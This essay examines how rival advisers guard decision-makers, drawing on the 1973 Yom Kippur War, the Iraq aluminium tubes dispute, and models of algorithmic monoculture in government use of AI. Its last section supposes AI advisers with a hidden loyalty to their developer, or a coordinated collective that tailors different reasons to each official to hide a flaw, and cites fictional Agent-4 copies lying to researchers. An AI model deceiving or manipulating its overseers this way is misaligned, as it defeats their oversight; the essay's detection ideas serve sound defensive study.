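Aman's analysts relied on a theory that Israelis later called the Conception. According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Good secret sources supported this sensible theory, and for a time it described Egyptian thinking correctly. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without the new aircraft. He planned to cross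 the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he could do this without striking Israel's airfields.

In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence (Aman), considered an attack unlikely. David Elazar, the Israeli military's chief of staff, took expensive precautions anyway. No attack came, which raised Zeira's reputation, although Egypt might have held back for reasons unrelated to the Conception, Aman's assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force.

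By the beginning of October, large Egyptian and Syrian forces stood on both fronts. Aman interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and attributed the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not send them on to headquarters. Then the families of Soviet advisers left Egypt and Syria in a hurry. On 5 October an Aman paper described the signs of war at length but still concluded that the probability of an Egyptian attack was low. That night Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, met his best Egyptian source in London, and before dawn he sent word that the war would start that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, when Israel had barely begun to call up its reserves. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers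 died in the war.

The government appointed an inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the Agranat Commission criticised the analysts' persistent attachment to the Conception and recommended removing Zeira and three other intelligence officers from their posts. It also recommended giving the government several assessors by creating a research unit in the Mossad, strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research department, and appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister.

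Rival assessors might have shown ministers that Aman's "low probability" estimate depended heavily on one assumption about aircraft, which a rival would have had good reason to question. Siman-Tov, whose superior did not pass on his papers, might also have had another office to send them to.

But a second assessor might not have reached a different conclusion. American intelligence agencies had their own satellites and analysts, and they also thought an attack was unlikely, partly because they assumed that the Israelis would know if one was coming. They gave up much of their independence by deferring to Aman's judgment.

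Aman also set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit, known in Israel by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra* (roughly, "the opposite seems likely"), reports directly to the head of the directorate. Such a unit can ask awkward questions, but it works for the same general and uses the same intelligence as the analysts it criticises, and its readers know that its job is to disagree. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised Israel.

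Officials can also get used to a devil's advocate, a problem that experiments on assigned dissent have studied. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites an example from the Vietnam War, described by James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Kennedy and Johnson. George Ball, the under secretary of state, regularly got a chance to argue against escalation, but it continued. Thomson supposed that Ball felt better for having spoken and that his colleagues felt better for having listened.

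### The aluminium tubes

In 2002 the United States had rival assessors, which Israel had lacked. The CIA and the Defense, State and Energy departments each had their own analysts, who disagreed about some aluminium tubes.

American intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength alloy tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had some of the government's best centrifuge experts. They thought the tubes were the wrong shape for an efficient centrifuge and more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. Iraq had already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in such rockets.

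The argument lasted more than a year without reaching the top of the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that George Tenet, the director of the CIA, did not know the views of all the agencies before September 2002, so until then he could have given the President only the CIA's view. The CIA also had contractors test the tubes without involving the Energy Department's experts.

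In September 2002 senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal paper that gives the joint judgment of all the agencies. The agencies produced it in under three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and cited the tubes as important evidence. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both the tubes and the larger conclusion. Congress authorised the use of force that October, and the United States invaded in March 2003. Investigators afterwards found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

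The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, had supported the CIA by calling the tubes unsuitable for rockets. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported that the centre's analysts did not know that similar rockets used the same alloy. To an outsider, the centre's opinion would have looked like expert confirmation from a separate agency.

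A rival adviser may be unwilling to dissent almost alone, even if it has better engineers than the CIA. The Energy Department weakened its dissent by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. One of its analysts told the commission that the department had not wanted to deny this before a war.

The number of agencies on each side was also misleading. Most agencies in the majority had no centrifuge experts of comparable standing, so their support added little to the CIA's argument. The public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes but did not name their agencies, so readers could not tell that the dissenters included the department that knew most about centrifuges. The Senate committee criticised this omission.

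All three of George's conditions were missing. The CIA had much better access to the President than the Energy Department did. Tenet ran both the CIA and the intelligence agencies as a group, so the head of one side in the dispute was responsible for managing it. (Congress separated the two jobs in December 2004.) The agencies also had less than three weeks to produce an estimate that would normally take months.

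Better conditions might have produced a more accurate estimate, but they might not have prevented the war. The Energy Department's experts were right about the tubes, but the administration also argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and on that question the dissenting agencies largely shared the majority's error. Pfiffner attributes the invasion largely to George W. Bush's political will. There were signs early in his presidency that Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and he overcame the reservations of Secretary of State Colin Powell and many Army officers.

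### When extra safeguards make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, criticised enthusiasm for duplication in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was responding to proposals for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* recommends his argument to people who run large investment funds, warning that backups can make an organisation less reliable.

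Sagan's first objection is that a single cause can disable several safeguards at once. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example from aviation, the field that had impressed Landau. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together there. Engineers had thought this practically impossible. The crew reached an airport using the remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

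Guards can also cause the failure they are supposed to prevent. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance. Likewise, each additional adviser with access to secrets is another person who could leak or sell them.

Another problem is that when several people are responsible for the same check, each may assume that someone else has done it. American analysts did something similar in 1973 when they relied on the Israelis to know whether war was coming. Rivals who gain from finding each other's mistakes are less likely to do this, so an official who tells her advisers to cooperate more closely may lose some of that checking.

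Sagan's remaining objection is that people take more risks when they think they have a backup. Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had two O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside, although Acquisition Talk uses the shuttle as an example of a system in which a single failure was fatal. Before the launch in January 1986, managers took some comfort from the second ring. The cold affected both rings, and both failed. An official might likewise approve a more dangerous operation because two advisers have endorsed it. If both advisers relied on the same source, she has taken on more risk without much more protection.

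These objections do not mean that a single adviser is generally safer, but a few rivals who distrust one another may protect an official better than a dozen advisers who each assume someone else has checked.

### Delay and the choice of agreeable advice

Debate also takes time, and a divided group may never reach a decision. In *The Polythink Syndrome*, Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe advisory groups whose members hold so many different views that the process becomes disjointed and ends in paralysis. George notes in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that crises strain the system just when balanced debate matters most. Kennedy had almost a week to discuss the Soviet missiles in Cuba before he announced his response. An official with twenty minutes would probably do better to hear one good adviser and ask what would change that adviser's mind.

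Officials also shop for the advice they want. Suppose each adviser would wrongly approve a bad plan 20% of the time, independently of the others. An official who consults five and listens to any who says yes will get approval for the bad plan 67% of the time. This is the brake calculation in reverse, since each extra adviser makes her less safe by adding another chance of a wrong approval.

Policy officials in the Pentagon did something like this during the dispute over the tubes. They gave senior decision-makers their own assessments, which described closer links between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies accepted. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general judged this work inappropriate, though not illegal. Its defenders could fairly say that the officials had only offered the kind of competing analysis that reformers had recommended since 1973.

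A government with several advisers can at least find out afterwards whose advice it ignored. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee could determine which experts had been right about Iraq's aluminum tubes because the Energy Department had put its objections in writing before the war.

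## Many officials relying on one adviser

A government that keeps all its departments, staffs and rival agencies can still lose most of their value as checks if they all ask the same AI system for advice. In an advice monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same adviser or on near-identical ones. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest if every field grows the same variety.

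*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines algorithmic monoculture broadly enough to include systems that share only components, such as a dataset or an underlying model. By this definition, a treasury and a foreign ministry can belong to the same monoculture even if their chatbots have different names and instructions, and the two ministers would probably not notice.

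A shared adviser can make a group slightly worse off even in normal years, and even when it is more accurate than every adviser it replaces. The comparison with farming leaves this out, since it suggests that a monoculture does well in normal years and fails badly in a rare bad one.

### Two employers and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show how this can happen with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own interviewers or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' interviewers make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than the interviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

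Suppose the employers are two ministries, each hiring a chief economist from the same three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either ministry. Each ministry's interviewers rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared system does so 60% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the interviewers and 2.2 for the system.) The table gives the average value of the person a ministry hires.

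| This ministry uses | The other uses its interviewers | The other uses the shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewers | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The shared system | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each ministry does better with the shared system, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 61.9 instead of the 62.1 it would have had if both had kept their interviewers.

The loss falls on whichever ministry chooses second. If both use the system, the top-ranked candidate has already been hired, so the second ministry gets the runner-up, who is worth 50 on average. If both use their own interviewers, the second ministry gets its own first choice more often than not, and its hire is worth 52.7 on average. Sharing the system therefore lowers the average value of the second ministry's hire by 2.7 and raises the first's by only 2.5. Neither ministry wants to be the only one to go back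 to its interviewers, because it would then be competing with a ministry that is more likely to have already hired the best candidate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

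Their proof starts with an algorithm that is no more accurate than the interviewers. A firm whose competitor uses this algorithm would rather keep its own interviewers. If the algorithm gradually improves, the firm will at some point be indifferent between the two. If it keeps its interviewers at that point, it does worse than if both firms used interviewers, because its competitor has a better ranking. If it shares the algorithm, it does equally badly. Once the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm has a reason to adopt it, but both are still worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

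The loss in the ministries example is only 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with three candidates and normally distributed errors in which the loss is about 4%. In another of their cases, with three firms, average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the interviewers, everyone gains from sharing it. The effect also depends on the pattern of errors. It disappears under one standard model of ranking, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. Their theorem shows that sharing a better adviser can hurt everyone, but an official could not infer from it that her own government would lose.

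Employers can also use a shared ranking better than these firms do. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that the total value of the people hired can rise greatly if firms treat the ranking as information and account for what other firms will do. For example, a ministry might approach a good candidate further down the list whom other ministries are unlikely to approach.

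### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) gives a limit on the loss for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) The total value of the people hired under the best possible choice of rankings is at most twice the total when each firm picks the ranking that suits it.

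When firms choose rankings selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of what it would be under the best choice of rankings. Some of the people hired under the best choice have already gone to firms that chose earlier, so their value is not lost. The rest are still available when their firm's turn comes. That firm could hire them, or people at least as good on average, by switching to the ranking it would use under the best choice. Since it prefers not to switch, it must already be doing at least as well. The selfish total is therefore at least as large as the value of either group, and one of the two groups must account for at least half of the best total.

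The loss can be nearly half. Suppose many firms are hiring and only two candidates are any good, one slightly better than the other. One shared ranking always puts the better candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another ranking reliably puts both good candidates near the top. Every firm uses the first ranking because it gives them a small chance of choosing first and getting the better candidate, so the other good candidate almost certainly goes unhired.

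Kleinberg and colleagues find their answer reassuring, but a government might still worry about losing half the value of its appointments. The limit also requires each source of advice to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, given where everybody else stands in the ranking. If bias can make the right order only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of five. If the bias is unrestricted, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

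An adviser like Agent-5 could easily break this condition, because it might rank candidates by how useful they are to it. The proof also assumes that firms are free to switch to another ranking when doing so would benefit them, but a civil servant cannot switch if the department has ordered everyone to use one system.

### Which government decisions resemble hiring

Appointments fit the model most closely, because two ministries cannot employ the same person as chief economist. If the ministries share a system that underrates certain candidates, such as economists who have spent their careers abroad, those candidates will tend to rank low on every ministry's list.

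*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 paper), offers the fullest defence of sharing an algorithm. It points out that employers with a fixed number of posts will hire the same number of people whether or not they share a ranking. Sharing may change who misses out, but it does not leave more people without work.

This defence does not cover security clearances, visas or licences, which are usually not limited in number. Suppose five agencies each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. All five will reject her one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share one system. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

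Sharing one adviser can also lead research agencies to abandon good ideas. If a good approach to fusion power has bad luck in its first experiments, an adviser who recommends whatever looks best today will tell an agency to drop it, and the agency will never learn that it was good. Suppose this happens 30% of the time. If five agencies share the adviser and its data, all five will drop the approach 30% of the time, compared with only 0.24% if they run their own trials and draw their own conclusions. One agency's success should then be enough to bring the others back.

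Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They model it as a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each player picks the machine with the better average so far, based on either everyone's results or only those of their own group. In simulations of 1,000 plays, dividing the players into more groups made the combined results more likely to identify the better machine. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate groups do better over any sufficiently long series of plays.

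They do not think the objection is decisive, because a shared adviser can be designed to recommend some uncertain options in order to learn about them. Enough variety can also arise by accident if users have different tastes or a few of them ignore the recommendations. Governments might find it easier than companies do to try uncertain options deliberately, since a research council can accept a worse result this year to learn something useful for the next. But somebody has to decide that the adviser should work this way, and a minister who asks for the most promising project will not want a less promising one.

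Many other decisions do not compete. When the environment ministry decides how high to build a flood barrier and the treasury forecasts tax receipts, neither takes an option away from the other, so a more accurate shared adviser improves both decisions on average. The main objection to sharing an adviser in such cases is that it may be wrong for everybody at once.

### Fifteen departments

Suppose 15 departments must each decide whether to prepare for a recession next year. If each has a separate adviser who is right 80% of the time, and the advisers' errors are independent, three departments will be wrong on average. If all 15 share one system that is right 95% of the time, the average falls to 0.75, but in 5% of cases all 15 will be wrong together.

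| Arrangement | Average number wrong | None wrong | At least 8 wrong | All 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 separate advisers, independent errors | 3 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 1 in 30 billion |
| One shared system | 0.75 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 separate advisers who share a view in a quarter of cases | 3 | 23% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 12 departments share the system, 3 keep separate advisers | 1.2 | 49% | 5% | 0.04% |
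| All follow the majority of 15 independent advisers | 0.06 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Whether the shared system is worth its risk depends on how damage grows as more departments are wrong at once. If each department's mistake does the same damage whatever the others do, sharing cuts the expected damage by three-quarters. If damage grows with the square of the number of departments that are wrong, the expected damage is almost equal (11.4 for separate advisers and 11.25 for the shared system). If it grows with the cube, the shared system's expected damage is more than three times as high.

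For most routine decisions, the damage probably just adds up. If one department orders too many laptops, the cost is much the same whether or not another department does too. Damage grows faster when departments rely on one another to recover. A treasury that expected the recession can lend money to a health ministry that did not, but if neither has prepared, both will need help. A government that could cope with seven unprepared departments but not eight would fail about twelve times as often with the shared system as with independent advisers. Joint errors are also worse when a decision is hard to reverse, as in war, or when nobody outside the group is left to notice the mistake.

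The comparison so far is too favorable to separate advisers, because real ones are seldom independent. Hedden and Raghavan note that human decision-makers share biases, such as the tendency of hiring managers to overrate good-looking candidates. The departments' economists may well have read the same forecasts. If they share a view in a quarter of cases, and that view is right 80% of the time, all 15 departments will be wrong together 5% of the time, as often as with the shared system, and they will make four times as many mistakes on average. This government would gain by sharing the better adviser and would lose hardly any protection against all its departments being wrong at once. Before replacing its advisers, it would therefore want to know how often they have all been wrong together, which may be harder to find out than how often each was wrong.

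But the 5% error rate also understates the risk of a shared system, because errors need not occur by chance. A foreign government that discovered where the system fails could time its actions to exploit those failures. With 15 independent advisers, that government would have to deceive most of them separately. The 95% accuracy rate must also come from past questions with checkable answers, and questions about the next recession may differ from those.

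The departments can also keep their separate advisers and share the advice. If they pool the opinions of all 15 advisers and follow the majority, they are all wrong in only 0.4% of cases, and they do better than the shared system on every measure in the table. Hedden and Raghavan's version of this idea is an "ensemble", a single algorithm that combines many. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

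The pool works only while its members remain different, because correlated errors limit how many independent advisers the group is equivalent to. It is also expensive. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. A finance minister would probably ask why the government needs 15 forecasting teams when everybody uses the combined forecast, and cutting teams would show savings in the first year's budget.

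A compromise that adds fewer mistakes is for 12 departments to share the system while three keep their own advisers. The average number of mistakes rises from 0.75 to 1.2, but all 15 departments are wrong together in only one case in 2,500. At least one department would nearly always have prepared for the recession that the system missed. But no department would volunteer to be one of the three, because each would make four times as many mistakes for the benefit of the rest. The three would have to be ordered to do it, and perhaps protected from criticism when they were wrong.

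One shared system makes some problems easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when all the outcomes come from one algorithm's ranking than when they come from many algorithms interacting. An auditor has one system to test, and a correction reaches every department at once, but so does a new fault.

### Hearing the same answer three times

Officials who all rely on one adviser may also misjudge how much support its advice has. Intelligence officers call it "circular reporting" when several reports look separate but trace back to one source. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies received about a hundred reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

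Suppose an official starts with even odds on whether a foreign army is about to attack. A system that is right 80% of the time tells her that it is, and two colleagues then say they also expect an attack. If she treats these as three independent and equally reliable reports, her odds rise to 64 to 1 and she becomes 98.5% confident. But if both colleagues only passed on the same system's answer, they add no evidence, like the followers in Goldman's example who believe whatever their guru says, and she should still be only 80% confident. If she would order a mobilisation only when at least 95% sure, this mistake would lead her to order one.

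This can happen even if her colleagues don't mislead her. One of them may have read the system's answer and later remember it as his own opinion. The system can also end up confirming its own answers. If an aide files a memo drafted with the system, the system may later retrieve that memo as evidence and cite the aide as its author.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people account for a shared source when they know exactly how it works. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and were paid for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D.

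In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess from them was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and the other two in the same way, so both groups had the same information. But anyone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen got 9.88, because this gives A's estimate a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. (The true number was 10, so in this task the mistake happened to help.)

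In nine of the ten tasks, the second group's answers differed significantly from the first group's in the direction of double-counting. The participants had passed a quiz on how the numbers were produced, and they had five minutes for each task. In an appendix to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann measure the error on a scale from 0, for somebody who allows fully for the shared source, to 1, for somebody who ignores it. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but barely changed the median error, which was 0.68 at normal payments and 0.65 at triple payments. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and test scores tended to make smaller errors.

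Double-counting made people's guesses swing too far towards whatever A had reported, though it did not push them up or down on average. Officials who all rely on one adviser might similarly overreact to its warnings in one month and to its reassurances in the next.

However, the median error fell to zero when Enke and Zimmermann used only two computers and one average. In another version, the same participants worked with both the separate estimates and the averages, which drew their attention to the difference, and the vast majority answered correctly. This suggests that people have more trouble noticing the shared source than doing the arithmetic.

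An official has a harder task than these students in one respect, because nobody gives her a diagram of who has consulted whom. But she can ask each colleague whether his view came from the system, which takes a few seconds. Intelligence analysts also learn to trace their sources, so they may do better than students guessing the contents of a container. Tracing is difficult, though, when a colleague has combined the system's answer with his own knowledge.

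### Governments that have begun to share advisers

No government is known to depend on one system as the officials in *AI 2027* do, but the United Arab Emirates has adopted an arrangement with a similar formal structure. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Its tasks include analysing these bodies' decisions in real time and giving them technical advice.

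In April 2026, the government renamed the council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies that federal entities submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. A proposal could therefore receive advice from the same system on an entity's board, in the council and in the Cabinet. A minister might mistake this for three separate reviews. If the people at each stage examined the proposal themselves, their reviews would still be useful, but the system's three endorsements would count as one.

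The evidence behind the advice may become more uniform too. In June 2026 the UAE created a single national authority for data, AI and digital government. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026) lists managing government data and sharing it across federal entities among the authority's duties. Sharing data should help departments that have been working from poor or outdated figures, but an error in the shared data could reach every department that uses it, even if they used different AI models.

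In September 2026 the UAE government started to use a "Cabinet AI Advisor", made up of 32 specialised assistants that work with ministers around the clock. They analyse policies and laws, assess their effects and make recommendations, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). How many independent opinions ministers get from the 32 assistants depends on whether the assistants run on different models and use different data. Similarly, the 17 partners mentioned in The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) could bring 17 different models or 17 services built on one. That week the Cabinet also discussed FedAI, a new government AI platform described in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

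This evidence shows that ministers have access to the systems and that the government wants them to use them, but not that the advice has changed a decision. The government's announcements do not identify a policy that the Cabinet adopted, rejected or amended because of the system's advice. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), specialists from a government training programme predict that the Cabinet AI Advisor will support ministers without replacing their judgment, though these specialists have some reason to speak well of the project. One also calls for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

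In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, opened a platform where federal agencies could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But individual officials may still consult only one. In early 2026 the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Anthropic to OpenAI after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The order followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military uses of its models.

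The change shows that an American department can still stop using an AI adviser, which officials in *AI 2027* would find very hard. It also shows how a government with several suppliers can have a monoculture inside each department. The department's staff did not individually choose the new model after comparing its answers with the old one's. If the two models interpret policy texts differently, the advice that diplomats around the world received on the same questions could have changed all at once. It is not publicly known whether any diplomatic decision changed as a result.

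Ten of the eleven AI tools in the UK Cabinet Office run on American models. The models could come from competing companies and the tools may do different jobs, so this doesn't prove that officials rely on a single adviser. But all ten are exposed to decisions made in Washington. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. It cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. If access were cut off, departments that had replaced their human advisers with these tools could all be left without either at about the same time.

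In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often used AI chatbots, if only for a second opinion. He named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and said he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information.

Kristersson used chatbots from two developers and apparently asked them for objections, both sensible practices. But he also said that his colleagues used AI in their work. If he asked ChatGPT about a proposal that a colleague had prepared with ChatGPT, he would have learned little from its approval. His account establishes that he used the tools, while the other governments' announcements do not establish this for any particular minister, but he did not describe a decision that the tools changed.

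Better evidence of influence would require records from before and after the advice. A minister could write down her preferred option, consult the system and then record her decision, so that researchers could count how often she moved towards its recommendation. She might have changed her mind anyway, so they would also need to study decisions made without the system. A government could make this possible by introducing the system to some boards a year before others. The UAE planned to put its system on every federal board from the same month, which would leave researchers without an obvious comparison group inside the federal government.

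## One adviser with a common memory and common aims

The danger of officials sharing one AI adviser depends on what its copies have in common. Each official may talk to a separate copy with no access to the other conversations, so the copies share only their errors. The copies may also share a hidden bias, or a hidden loyalty to somebody, that each acts on alone. Or they may form a collective that pools what every official tells it and coordinates its replies, like the Agent-5 collective that advises most senior officials in AI 2027. The chatbots that governments use today are much closer to separate copies, although some keep a memory for each user.

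An official who compares notes with a colleague would find out different things in each case.

### Three officials and one question

Suppose an AI system plans the shipment of American military supplies, and an officer approves every order. The Pentagon proposes to let the system issue the orders itself. A senator has to vote on the change, a Cabinet secretary has to find the money for it, and a general has to deal with the results. Each asks the system whether the change is a good idea. Suppose it is a bad idea, because the system plans poorly when an enemy jams communications.

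If the copies share only their errors, all three officials may hear "yes" for much the same reason. The system's training data included many reports of successful peacetime trials and few about jamming, so each copy cites the faster deliveries and leaves out the jamming. When the officials compare notes, they should notice how similar the answers are and realize that they have only one opinion between them. They will not learn that it is wrong, since every copy left out the same thing. But if the general happened to mention jamming in his question, his copy may well have said "no", and the three can then work out which fact the answer depends on.

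Suppose the developer's chief executive has secretly had the system trained to favour anything that gives his company a larger role. The copies cannot communicate, so each makes its own case to the official it advises. The senator worries about losing control, and her copy assures her that officers will still check every order. The general complains about paperwork, and his copy tells him that officers will no longer have to look at the orders. Comparing conclusions will show the two officials only that they agree, but if they also compare reasons, they will find that one of them has been told something false.

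In the AI Futures Project's fictional slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers catch isolated copies of Agent-4 lying by asking each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies are versions saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on. They all claim that the research is too complicated for humans to understand, which they can agree on without communicating because it is the simplest lie. But they can't keep up the lie when the researchers, who know the subject, ask about details. Police officers question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. An official who suspects her adviser should therefore ask for details that she and a colleague can compare.

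Honest copies sometimes contradict each other too, so a contradiction does not reveal a motive. Telling loyalty from carelessness requires checking how often many mistakes help the developer. Suppose auditors find 20 mistakes on questions in which the developer had a stake. If careless mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, 15 or more of the 20 will help it only about 2% of the time. A loyalty that affected only the three most important questions of the year would be much harder to detect, since three careless mistakes would all help the developer one time in eight. Two officials will seldom know of 20 such mistakes between them, but a government that kept records of all its officials' conversations with the system might.

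A collective can avoid contradicting itself. It knows from earlier conversations that the senator has promised jobs at a port in her state, that the secretary has to cut his budget, and that the general once ran short of ammunition. It tells the senator that the change would bring work to the port, the secretary that it would save money, and the general that it would get ammunition to the front sooner. All three claims may be true, but none of the officials hears about the jamming. The collective also knows that they will meet on Thursday, so it can suggest a minor objection to the general and give the secretary a good answer to it.

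On Thursday, each official finds that two colleagues with different jobs have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. This would normally be reassuring because, as Goldman argued, people who reach a conclusion independently add evidence for it. Suppose three officials who think for themselves give different reasons 60% of the time, while three who repeat what separate copies of the AI told them do so 20% of the time. Hearing different reasons then triples the odds that the officials thought for themselves rather than repeating the copies. But if the copies act as a collective that would arrange for different reasons 90% of the time, hearing them cuts the odds that the officials thought for themselves, rather than being coordinated, by a third. Officials who have not considered coordination will feel safer the more carefully they compare their reasons.

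They might do better to compare what their advisers know. The senator could tell her copy, falsely, that she will oppose any plan that closes a certain depot, and the general could watch whether his copy starts to defend the depot. Intelligence services plant details this way to trace leaks. If the depot comes up, the copies probably share a memory, but the officials learn little if it doesn't, because a careful collective would not mention it. They would also have to arrange the test where the system could not observe them, which is difficult because they use it to manage their email and diaries.

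The senator and the general could also swap roles, each asking the question as the other would. If the recommendation stays the same but the reasons change to suit whoever seems to be asking, the stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. This would justify suspicion but not much more, because human advisers also choose arguments to suit their listeners.

### Clients who are supposed to check one another

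The senator's job includes finding out whether the secretary and the general are wasting money. Suppose the general tells the adviser about a failed test, and the senator later asks it how the programme is going. If the adviser tells her about the test, it betrays the general's confidence, and if it says all is well, it deceives her. It could refuse to answer, but she might then guess that something had gone wrong. Even an honest adviser would face this conflict, because both of them are its clients. A separate copy with no memory of the general's conversation would have nothing to hide, but it also couldn't tell her about the failed test.

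Lawyers have detailed rules for such conflicts. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, generally forbid a lawyer to act for one client directly against another current client unless both give informed consent in writing. Even with consent, a lawyer cannot represent clients on both sides of a lawsuit. The rules also generally treat all the lawyers in a firm as one lawyer. If a partner in Boston cannot take a case because it conflicts with her work for a client, a partner in Denver who has never met that client usually can't either. The firm cannot normally solve this by forbidding the two partners to talk, though the rules allow such barriers in some cases where a lawyer brought the conflict from a previous firm.

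If governments applied law firms' conflict-of-interest rules to copies of an AI model, a model that advised the general on his programme could not also advise the senator about it. That would be stricter than confidentiality requires, because a copy that starts every conversation afresh doesn't remember what anyone else told it. But the rules also protect loyalty. Partners share the firm's profits, so each has a reason to favour its largest client even if they never discuss the case. Copies with a hidden loyalty would also share a motive, and separating their memories would not remove it.

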